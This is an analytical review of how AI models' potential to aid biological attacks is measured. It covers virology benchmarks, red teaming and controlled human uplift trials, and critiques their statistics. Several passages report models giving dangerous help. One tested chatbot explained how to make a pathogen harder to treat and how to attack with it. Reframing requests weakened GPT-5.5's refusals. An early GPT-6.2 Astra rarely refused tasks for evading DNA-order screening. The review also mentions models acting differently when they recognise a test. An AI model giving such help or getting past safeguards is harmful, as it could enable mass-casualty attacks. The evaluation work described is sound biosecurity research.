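Some of the paper's summary figures are inconsistent with its other results. It reports that 47.6% of answers were either hazardous or both accurate and complete, but its breakdown gives at least 75.9% for every category, so one of the two must be wrong. The paper also combines the ratings into a risk score using a formula that multiplies two parts. With this formula, an answer with average ratings would score about 300 before adjustments, but the reported mean is 33. Adding the two parts gives about 35, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. The simple percentages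 in the table don't depend on that formula.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with an image, about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but leave out openly hazardous material and general methods that any molecular biologist would know.

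Each question has several correct answers, and the model has to select all of them and nothing else. This rule makes scores lower than most people would expect. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist gets the whole question right 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 91% of the time gets 62%. This invented example shows how a moderate difference in knowledge can become a large difference in score.

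About three dozen virologists answered test questions in their own specialties. They had internet access and averaged 22.1%, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. The more recent scores below come from SecureBio's own testing, including its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

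| Model | Date | Score on the full VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | November 2026 | about 61% |

Another forum post, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, uses a formula that makes such scores easier to compare across tests:

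> (model's score − experts' score) ÷ (1 − experts' score)

The result is 0 for a model at the experts' level and 1 for a perfect score. On the VCT, o3 gets 0.28 and GPT-6.2 Astra gets 0.50. GPT-6.2 Astra's raw score is nearly three times the average expert's, but only halfway from the experts' level to a perfect score.

Published VCT scores often refer to different versions of the test. Some developers use only the questions without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives such a score and warns that it does not apply to the full benchmark. It puts the full set at 279 questions rather than 322. Of these 279, 172 need images, so Beam answered only 107. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 55% to 61% for "the latest models" without naming the version. SecureBio's highest recorded score on the full set was 52.0% in April 2026, so the newspaper's figures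 may come from the text-only questions. The article also describes such scores as comparable to those of teams of top virologists, which is a more modest claim than beating individuals.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. The figures for both Astra models are "refusal-corrected", meaning SecureBio left out the questions a model declined to answer. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it can overstate the knowledge of a model that refuses often. If a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 8 right, its corrected score is 80%, although the other 90 questions may have been harder. On a sister test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on this measure while refusing over 90% of the questions. SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5 on the VCT, so its 52.0% score needs no correction.

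The expert baseline is also less reliable than the model scores. Researchers can run a model through the test ten times, but each expert answers only some of the questions, and only once. On SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, the only specialist who did better than GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

### What the other tests measure

The best-known older test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the test's biology part as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench tests skills that any biologist might use, such as finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company has also used tests more directly related to an attack. OpenAI built two of them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy,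 and added a new one, TroubleshootingBench.

| Test | What the model has to do | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Answer 1,273 multiple-choice questions | It knows facts that could be misused |
| LAB-Bench | Solve everyday research problems | It can help plan ordinary laboratory work |
| Long-form biothreat questions | Write answers about five stages of an attack | It can explain how the stages work |
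| Tacit-knowledge questions | Answer questions that might otherwise require contacting a paper's authors | It knows things that are hard to look up |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find what went wrong when using real protocols | It can advise on practical problems |

Several of these tests are saturated or close to it. Anterola and colleagues judge this to be true of the long-form questions, and it is probably true of WMDP, since Epoch AI found near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. In a talk published as *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher called many biology tests "pretty much saturated". The forum post comparing 27 models found that the best had passed the experts on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. Scores on LAB-Bench's protocol questions had more than doubled, but the post did not list them among the tests where models had overtaken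 experts. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard that scores every model with the same settings, partly to show when a test has stopped being useful.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that major models could reliably write protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. The same month, two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, showed that commercial models could help with a particularly difficult stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. These findings are strong evidence that models can help with more than textbook facts. But a person still has to carry out the protocol, and Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that producing a virus takes more than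 putting genetic material into cells.

Other tests have the model work as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task of many steps on its own. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends choosing tasks that correspond to steps on a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. Its tasks include designing DNA fragments, getting past the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did better than the median specialist on this benchmark. On a newer test of getting past these checks, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

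*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that tests of recall miss the extra risk from biological design tools. It therefore has language models design mutations with the help of these tools, and checks the designs against existing laboratory data. Using existing data is much safer and cheaper than making the organisms, but it limits the test to designs similar to ones already measured.

### Why a low score reassures more than a high one

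According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, uses WMDP and LAB-Bench in a preliminary round of testing. The in-depth round includes laboratory experiments with human participants and questions about weapons development. The cheaper tests come first because a model that scores poorly on them may not need the expensive ones.

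A benchmark used in this way is a rule-out test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a small group of novices held back mainly by specialised laboratory techniques. A model would be worrying if it could give them PhD-level advice. A model that cannot answer questions about failed experiments cannot give that advice, but if it can answer them, the novices may still be unable to use the advice. People who take the VCT with a chatbot's help, for instance, score well below the chatbot by itself.

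Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice. A model that could help would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that could not would pass 40%. If the model fails, the chance that it could help falls from 20% to 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 37%. If every model passes, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

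A benchmark can stop working as a rule-out test long before it is saturated. At 61%, the VCT can still be used to compare two models' virology knowledge, but every leading model now scores too high for a developer to argue that its knowledge falls short of the specialists'. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

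A developer can therefore no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks the relevant knowledge. It has to show either that safeguards keep the knowledge from attackers, which calls for tests of refusals, or that people gain little from it in practice, which calls for trials with people. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra reflects this change. It examined versions of the model with different safeguards, and its most important finding was about refusals rather than knowledge.

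OpenAI has also moved to harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several from the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in November. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, it invents new methods in computational biology. A third measures how much of a several-week laboratory project the model can complete in a simulation, using harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result on this third test. These tests measure whether a model can do the work of a skilled researcher. A poor result would be reassuring about expert attackers, but it would not restore the old argument about novices, who need much less.

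### Contamination and weak elicitation

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. It can then score well without having the skill that the test is meant to measure. Weak elicitation is the opposite problem, in which evaluators fail to bring out the model's best performance. They may give it poor instructions, too little computing time or the wrong tools, or its refusals may hide what it knows. (A model that recognises a test may also behave differently.)

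The next table continues the invented example, again starting from a 20% chance that the model could seriously help a novice.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 95% | 40% | 2% | 37% |
| Weak elicitation | 70% | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| Contamination | 99% | 80% | 1% | 24% |

Weak elicitation is the more serious problem for safety because it makes a fail less reassuring. In this example, a model that fails under weak elicitation is about five times as likely to be dangerous as the evaluators think. Contamination mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, which was already weak.

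The published tests provide some evidence about both shortcuts and contamination. SecureBio made a second version of the VCT that is harder to solve by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score. B3 has no published answers for a model to memorise. For the test of predicting experiments, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. This protects well against contamination, but 21 results are too few to detect small differences between models.

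Elicitation is harder to check because nobody knows how well the model could have done. GPT-5.5 lost marks on ABC-Bench partly through simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a script, which a little more help from the evaluators might have prevented. Refusals caused more trouble on a related test of protein design, where the model often declined a task but still gave part of the solution. Scoring every refusal as zero would understate what a user could learn from such replies, but excluding refusals would discard most of the data.

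### What red teaming can and cannot establish

Benchmarks cover only the questions their writers thought to include, whereas a specialist doing red teaming can follow up on an interesting reply and look for dangers that nobody had listed.

In the best-known recent case, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in *AI DIY Bioweapons, International Law, and the Problem of Attribution*, the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen harder to treat and how to carry out an attack with it. Relman did not name the company or the pathogen. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

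Relman's account shows that the chatbot could produce such an answer, at least in the version he tested. It does not show how often the chatbot would answer this way, whether the plan would have worked, or how much of it was already available online. A novice might not have got the same answers, since Relman knew what to ask and could judge the replies. But he also said that the chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If so, users may need less expertise than sceptics assume.

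To measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, researchers have to count attempts as well as successes. If a specialist holds 50 separate conversations and one produces a dangerous answer, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%. Gupta and colleagues' red teaming produced 6,829 conversations across four types of weapon, and each scenario specified the attacker's profile, goal and budget ($7,500 in the biological case). A sample that large allows much more precise rates, but they apply only to volunteers following those scenarios.

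In April 2026, three SecureBio experts with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. The model usually gave only general advice when a request looked dangerous, but reframing the request could weaken its refusals. It also proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. In another case, it misread a paper and defended its reading until an expert pointed out the mistake. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution probably limited its value to novices, but that its broad scientific advice might still help experienced people. The testing was too brief to establish how common these behaviors are.

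In a narrower exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. According to the passage Turner quotes, they found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Relman described a different test, with a pathogen that was already well known, so the two findings do not conflict. The GPT-6.2 Astra finding is the opinion of two people, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons.

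Benchmark results are easier for a company to act on, because it can repeat the test after making a change. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on the test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the same test, and released the model on 17 November. Every version with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the fix matters mainly if someone gets past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer.

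## Trials of people planning and solving problems at a desk

Novices who take the Virology Capabilities Test with a chatbot's help score well below the chatbot by itself, so a model's score is a poor guide to what a person using it can do. To find out what people gain from a model, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. The cheapest of these trials take place at a desk, where participants answer hard biology questions or write plans for hypothetical attacks.

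### How a controlled trial works

In the simplest design, a researcher divides volunteers into two groups at random. The control group can use the internet, and the treatment group can use the internet and a model. Both groups do the same task with the same time limit, and graders mark the results.

Random assignment keeps the groups alike. If volunteers chose their own group, the people who like chatbots might also be better with computers, and their group would do better even if the model were useless. But random assignment reliably evens out such differences only in large groups. In a group of eight where seven people score 30 and one scores 90, the one strong participant raises the average by a quarter, from 30 to 37.5.

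The control group gets internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, calls the internet "the most easily accessible alternative" to AI. A trial without such a group, like the MIT classroom exercise, cannot measure how much AI helps beyond what people could do with the internet alone.

Graders should not know which participants had the model, because knowing might make them more generous or more alarmed. Participants always know, because there is no convincing fake chatbot to give to the control group, so those with the model may try harder and those without it may give up early.

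Deciding in advance what counts as success matters most when a trial produces many scores. If there are twenty scores and the model affects none of them, about one will still appear to show an effect by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

### The first trials, in 2024

Two organisations published trials of this kind in early 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Specialists rated how viable the plans were, and the difference between the two groups' ratings was not statistically significant (p =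 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

RAND tested two models. Teams using one scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored slightly higher. The specialists scored plans rather than individual participants, so the sample size was 15, and only a very large effect would have been detectable. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects both what the models had learned and how well their safeguards worked.

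OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4, including a research version with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's evaluations as lacking control groups, but their comparison table lists this one as a randomised trial.

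A non-significant result from groups this small is weak evidence against uplift. Suppose the 50 experts were split evenly and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an invented but plausible figure. A true gain of 0.88 points would then be significant at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time, and less often after correcting for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with either no uplift for experts or a modest one.

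Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that are several generations old. People still cite them as evidence that chatbots do not help, although their results did not quite show that.

### Novices with several models and plenty of time

A more recent trial gave novices better models and many more hours. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The treatment group could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control group had ordinary web search with the AI summaries switched off.

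Ten participants had no science background and held degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models so that the researchers could compare each person's results in both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues gave them longer tasks, usually one each, and randomly assigned them to work with or without the models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a typical question to 13 hours for a six-part virology design task.

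Across all the tasks, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, so novices with models got roughly three and a half times as many answers right.

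| Task set | Novices with the internet | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The task set in the last row is the only one of the eight where the models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the published paper the task was based on. If so, much of the models' value on this kind of task is in finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version, and the models sometimes refused, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result either way.

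The novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the pathogen test. The experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. These comparisons favor the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The extra time may explain part of the novices' lead, although the control group had just as long and did far worse than the experts.

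### Why the model alone often did better

On most task sets, the best model scored higher by itself than the novices using it did, so the novices' answers left out much of what the model could have given them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Zhang and colleagues looked for reasons in the participants' notes. About half of those with models expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers, and most tried to check what they were told. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice who overrules a correct model makes the answer worse. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Both groups were also badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, participants with models were right about 45% of the time, and the control group about 35%.

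The one exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a person and a model can work well together on open-ended problems, but the evidence is thin because the set had 18 questions, so the lead amounts to about one question. A few participants also found questions from the set posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

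This makes it hard to infer from a model's solo score how much it would help an attacker. If novices get much less from a model than it can provide, benchmark scores overstate the present danger. But people could get better at using models, and someone who copied the model's answers would already have done better than the participants on most of these tests. The treatment group's scores also tended to rise during a session while the control group's hardly changed, so an hour-long trial may miss much of the effect.

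The study's most quoted safety finding is that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. A language model extracted this from their written comments, and not mentioning difficulty is weaker evidence than reporting none. The percentage fits 69 cases out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so it probably counts some people more than once. The Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out openly hazardous material, so a model's help with its questions does not necessarily mean that safeguards failed.

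Only ten people answered the written questions, which is a very small sample. They mostly received an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models, which most novices lack.

### Amazon's trial of attack plans

Answering questions is still some way from planning an attack. Gupta and colleagues had participants write whole plans, and their trial was much larger. They invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and the final count was 527 usable participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, a discrepancy too small to affect the results.)

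Each domain had a maximum level of training, which excluded people with a completed degree in the field. Every domain except nuclear also had a minimum, to exclude people who could not make sense of a model's advice. Gupta and colleagues argue that experts can already plan an attack and that including them would inflate the measured effect. I find the second claim unconvincing, because random assignment would put equally capable experts in both groups. The exclusion also leaves out people who matter for estimating the risk. In OpenAI's trial the experts gained more than the students, and in Righetti's risk model much of the added danger comes from people who have finished a science degree.

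The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- **Group A** wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second.
- **Group B** wrote a plan with a search engine and then stopped.
- **Group C** wrote a plan with the model from the start.

The first day lasted six hours and the second four. Comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B shows how much the model helps someone create a plan, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing group A's revised plans with its first drafts shows how much the model helps someone improve a plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

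The second comparison could overstate how much the model helped. Group A had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours and a night to think. No group revised its plans with only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the model.

Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security rated each plan blind, after staff had removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". Some clues may have survived, since Zhang and colleagues found in their own trial that answers written with models were longer and contained more step-by-step lists. If the experts' ratings were far apart, an additional expert joined them. They rated each stage as if all earlier stages had succeeded, which is the kind of conditional estimate a risk model needs.

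### No material uplift in biology

Gupta and colleagues found that biological-weapon plans written with the model were not materially better than plans written without it. However, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 19% of biological cases, well above the study's 10% threshold.

The study makes a large, general improvement in biological planning unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain near its own threshold. The rule required a gain of at least a tenth of the scale that was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each biological plan received 29 ratings: three technical and two security ratings for each of five stages, and four for the plan as a whole. If the correction covered all 29, a single comparison had to reach p = 0.0017 instead of 0.05. If the model added ten points on a 100-point scale, and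 individual plans varied with a standard deviation of 20 points (my assumption), then with 49 people in group C and 90 in the comparison group, one rating would pass the test for created plans a little over a third of the time. It would also have to pass for revised plans.

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether plans written with the model were reliable enough to work. They compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of delivering a weapon with a threshold based on past plots. They set the threshold at 26% because 23 of 89 past biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent led to its use.

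| Domain | Experts' estimate for plans written with the model | Threshold from past cases | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (moving stolen material) | 8% | 17% | No |

Whether the plans passed depended largely on the thresholds. The radiological plans passed with 23%, which would have failed by the biological standard, while the biological plans' 7% would just have passed by the radiological one. This part of the study also doesn't measure uplift, because it has no comparison with plans written without the model.

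The estimates are also shaky. The 7% for biology is the technical experts' figure, and the security specialists gave 25%. The two panels put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and 19.6% respectively, against a threshold of 4%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure each time. If they had averaged the two panels, biology would have exceeded the mass-casualty threshold.

### Did the radiological result meet the study's own rule?

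The study reports material uplift in only one domain, radiological weapons. Uplift counts as material only if at least one rating passes in both the comparison of created plans and the comparison of revised plans.

The summary table marks the radiological domain as having passed. But the text reports a significant gain only in the technical ratings of plans created with the model, and reports no matching gain in revised plans. According to the text, then, the radiological result meets half of the rule. The recommendations at the end of the paper also mention investigating only "generative uplift".

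There are some hints that the other half may be missing. Technical experts estimated a 28% chance of delivering a weapon for radiological plans written with the model from the start, but only 17% for plans revised with it. This isn't conclusive, because the rule compares the revised plans with their own first drafts, which may have been even worse. Gupta and colleagues also mention that the two comparisons moved significantly in opposite directions in at least one domain, which they don't name.

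The radiological finding was still a good reason to look further, because it showed a significant gain in creating plans. Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filters, and reported that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds, although the paper gives no sample size or scores for the retest. A warning sign is a more accurate description of the original result than "confirmed material uplift", the phrase in the paper's summary.

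### Anthropic's trial of acquisition plans

Anthropic runs smaller trials and reports them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. It presumably did not count OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study.

In *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. In the card, Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not mention random assignment or blind grading.

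The control group averaged 25% of the available marks, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Based on its own threat analysis, the company had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

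That caution was reasonable given the size of the groups. Anthropic reports the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio of the averages runs from about 1.75 to 3.6. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 improved the plans, but not precise enough to establish whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8.

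The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of marks, not of chances of success. Every participant in the trial, with or without Claude, made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure, so no one succeeded if success means a plan without such errors.

### Anthropic's trial of expert protocols

In a second kind of trial, described in *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed this trial too. Anthropic doesn't report how many experts took part, which makes the results hard to weigh.

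People often quote the figures from the two trials side by side, and Claude Opus 4 appears in both. I calculated the control scores for the protocol trials from the published ratios.

| Trial | Model | Score without Claude | Score with Claude | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plans, novices | Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Acquisition plans, novices | Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.53 |
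| Virus protocols, experts | Opus 4 | about 27% | 49.8% | about 22 points | 1.82 |
| Virus protocols, experts | Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 66.8% | about 33 points | 1.97 |

The uplift figures of 2.53 and 1.97 in the table come from different tasks, so they don't show that uplift fell between the two models. Within the protocol trials, the ratio barely rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but the difference in points grew by about half. The experts in the Opus 4.5 trial also had four days instead of two, and the extra time helped both groups, so Anthropic was right to compare each model with the control group from its own trial.

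Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that would count as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 among the experts with Claude. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold, with an uplift of 1.97 times, and missed the second more clearly, with an average of 5.8 failures. The uplift would have reached 2 times if the control group's average had been half a percentage point lower, so it shouldn't be treated as a clear miss, even though it falls below the threshold.

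Anthropic has kept running these trials. A later Anthropic system card lists a further virology protocol trial and a new one on creative biology.

### What grading an unexecuted plan can show

In the trials of attack plans and virus protocols, specialists grade written documents, which they can do quite well for some purposes. A specialist can often spot an error that would make a plan fail, and a plan that fails on paper will probably fail in practice if someone follows it exactly. Graders who use the same scoring sheet for every plan can also show which group wrote better ones, even if the sheet is too harsh or too lenient overall.

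Average marks are less useful for estimating the danger, because an attacker needs only one plan that works. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably make a virus protocol useless. With Opus 4, the experts' protocols averaged 8.36 critical failures, and with Opus 4.5 they averaged 5.8. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 76,000 would have none with Opus 4, compared with about 1 in 1,100 with Opus 4.5. The ratio of marks hardly changed between these trials, while the chance of a flawless protocol rose about seventyfold. (The real chances are probably higher than either figure, because someone who avoids one mistake is likely to avoid others, and the longer time limit accounts for some of the change.)

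A written plan also doesn't show how much its author understood. A participant can paste in a model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues thought that many of their participants' responses contained model-written text. The grade then partly reflects the model's work. This matters because a person who never understood the plan may not notice when something goes wrong halfway through.

Graded plans can also understate the danger. A real attacker could work past the two-day limit, try a step, see it fail, and ask the model what went wrong. An error that a grader counts as critical might then delay the attacker by a week instead of ending the project. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to allow for the time pressure on participants, but only by not penalising brief descriptions.

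A grader cannot tell from a written plan whether its author could do the physical work. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It is unsure how much practical skill matters. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Settling that disagreement requires trials in which novices do the work in a laboratory.

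## Trials of novices in a laboratory

To test whether a model helps novices do practical biology, researchers need a laboratory, a task that is harmless even if it goes wrong, and volunteers who can spare days or weeks. Few groups have run such trials, and the early ones were small or short.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience and randomly divided them into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, and the other also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. Both groups had the same three-day task of making laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Participants who failed could try again. At the end, the researchers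 tested the samples for proinsulin.

| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final sample contained the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, but its participant-by-participant results show two, which matches its total of three.)

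The first row favours ChatGPT, but a result at least this favourable would occur about 26% of the time if ChatGPT had made no difference. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more people would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. On the final measure, whether the sample contained the protein, the groups differed by one person.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let the researchers watch everyone attempt more of the task, but it gave both groups help that a lone attacker would lack.

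The pilot was more useful for showing what goes wrong when people work with models. In an earlier version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text answers from o1 seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that they were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think observations like these matter more than statistical tests, because people vary too much for small trials to give a clear yes or no. That is sensible for a pilot, but a company that wants to know whether its model doubles a novice's chance of success still needs a larger trial.

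They also concluded that their task was too easy. If most people can finish with only the internet, a model can't help much. They therefore recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. The next trial showed the drawback of that advice.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. The 153 participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each, or 156 hours in total. They had five tasks:

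- **micropipetting**, which means measuring out very small volumes of liquid accurately;
- **cell culture**, keeping human cells alive over several generations;
- **molecular cloning**, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA;
- **virus production**, making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself; and
- **RNA quantification**, measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

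The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together resemble the main laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out one continuous project from a sequence to a virus.

Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. Apart from safety training, they had no lessons in using the equipment. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked, and staff did not help.

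Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so they were novices in the laboratory, but many knew some biology.

An independent statistician assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group. The internet group could use search engines, watch YouTube and read forums, but could not ask anyone for help. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries. The model group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

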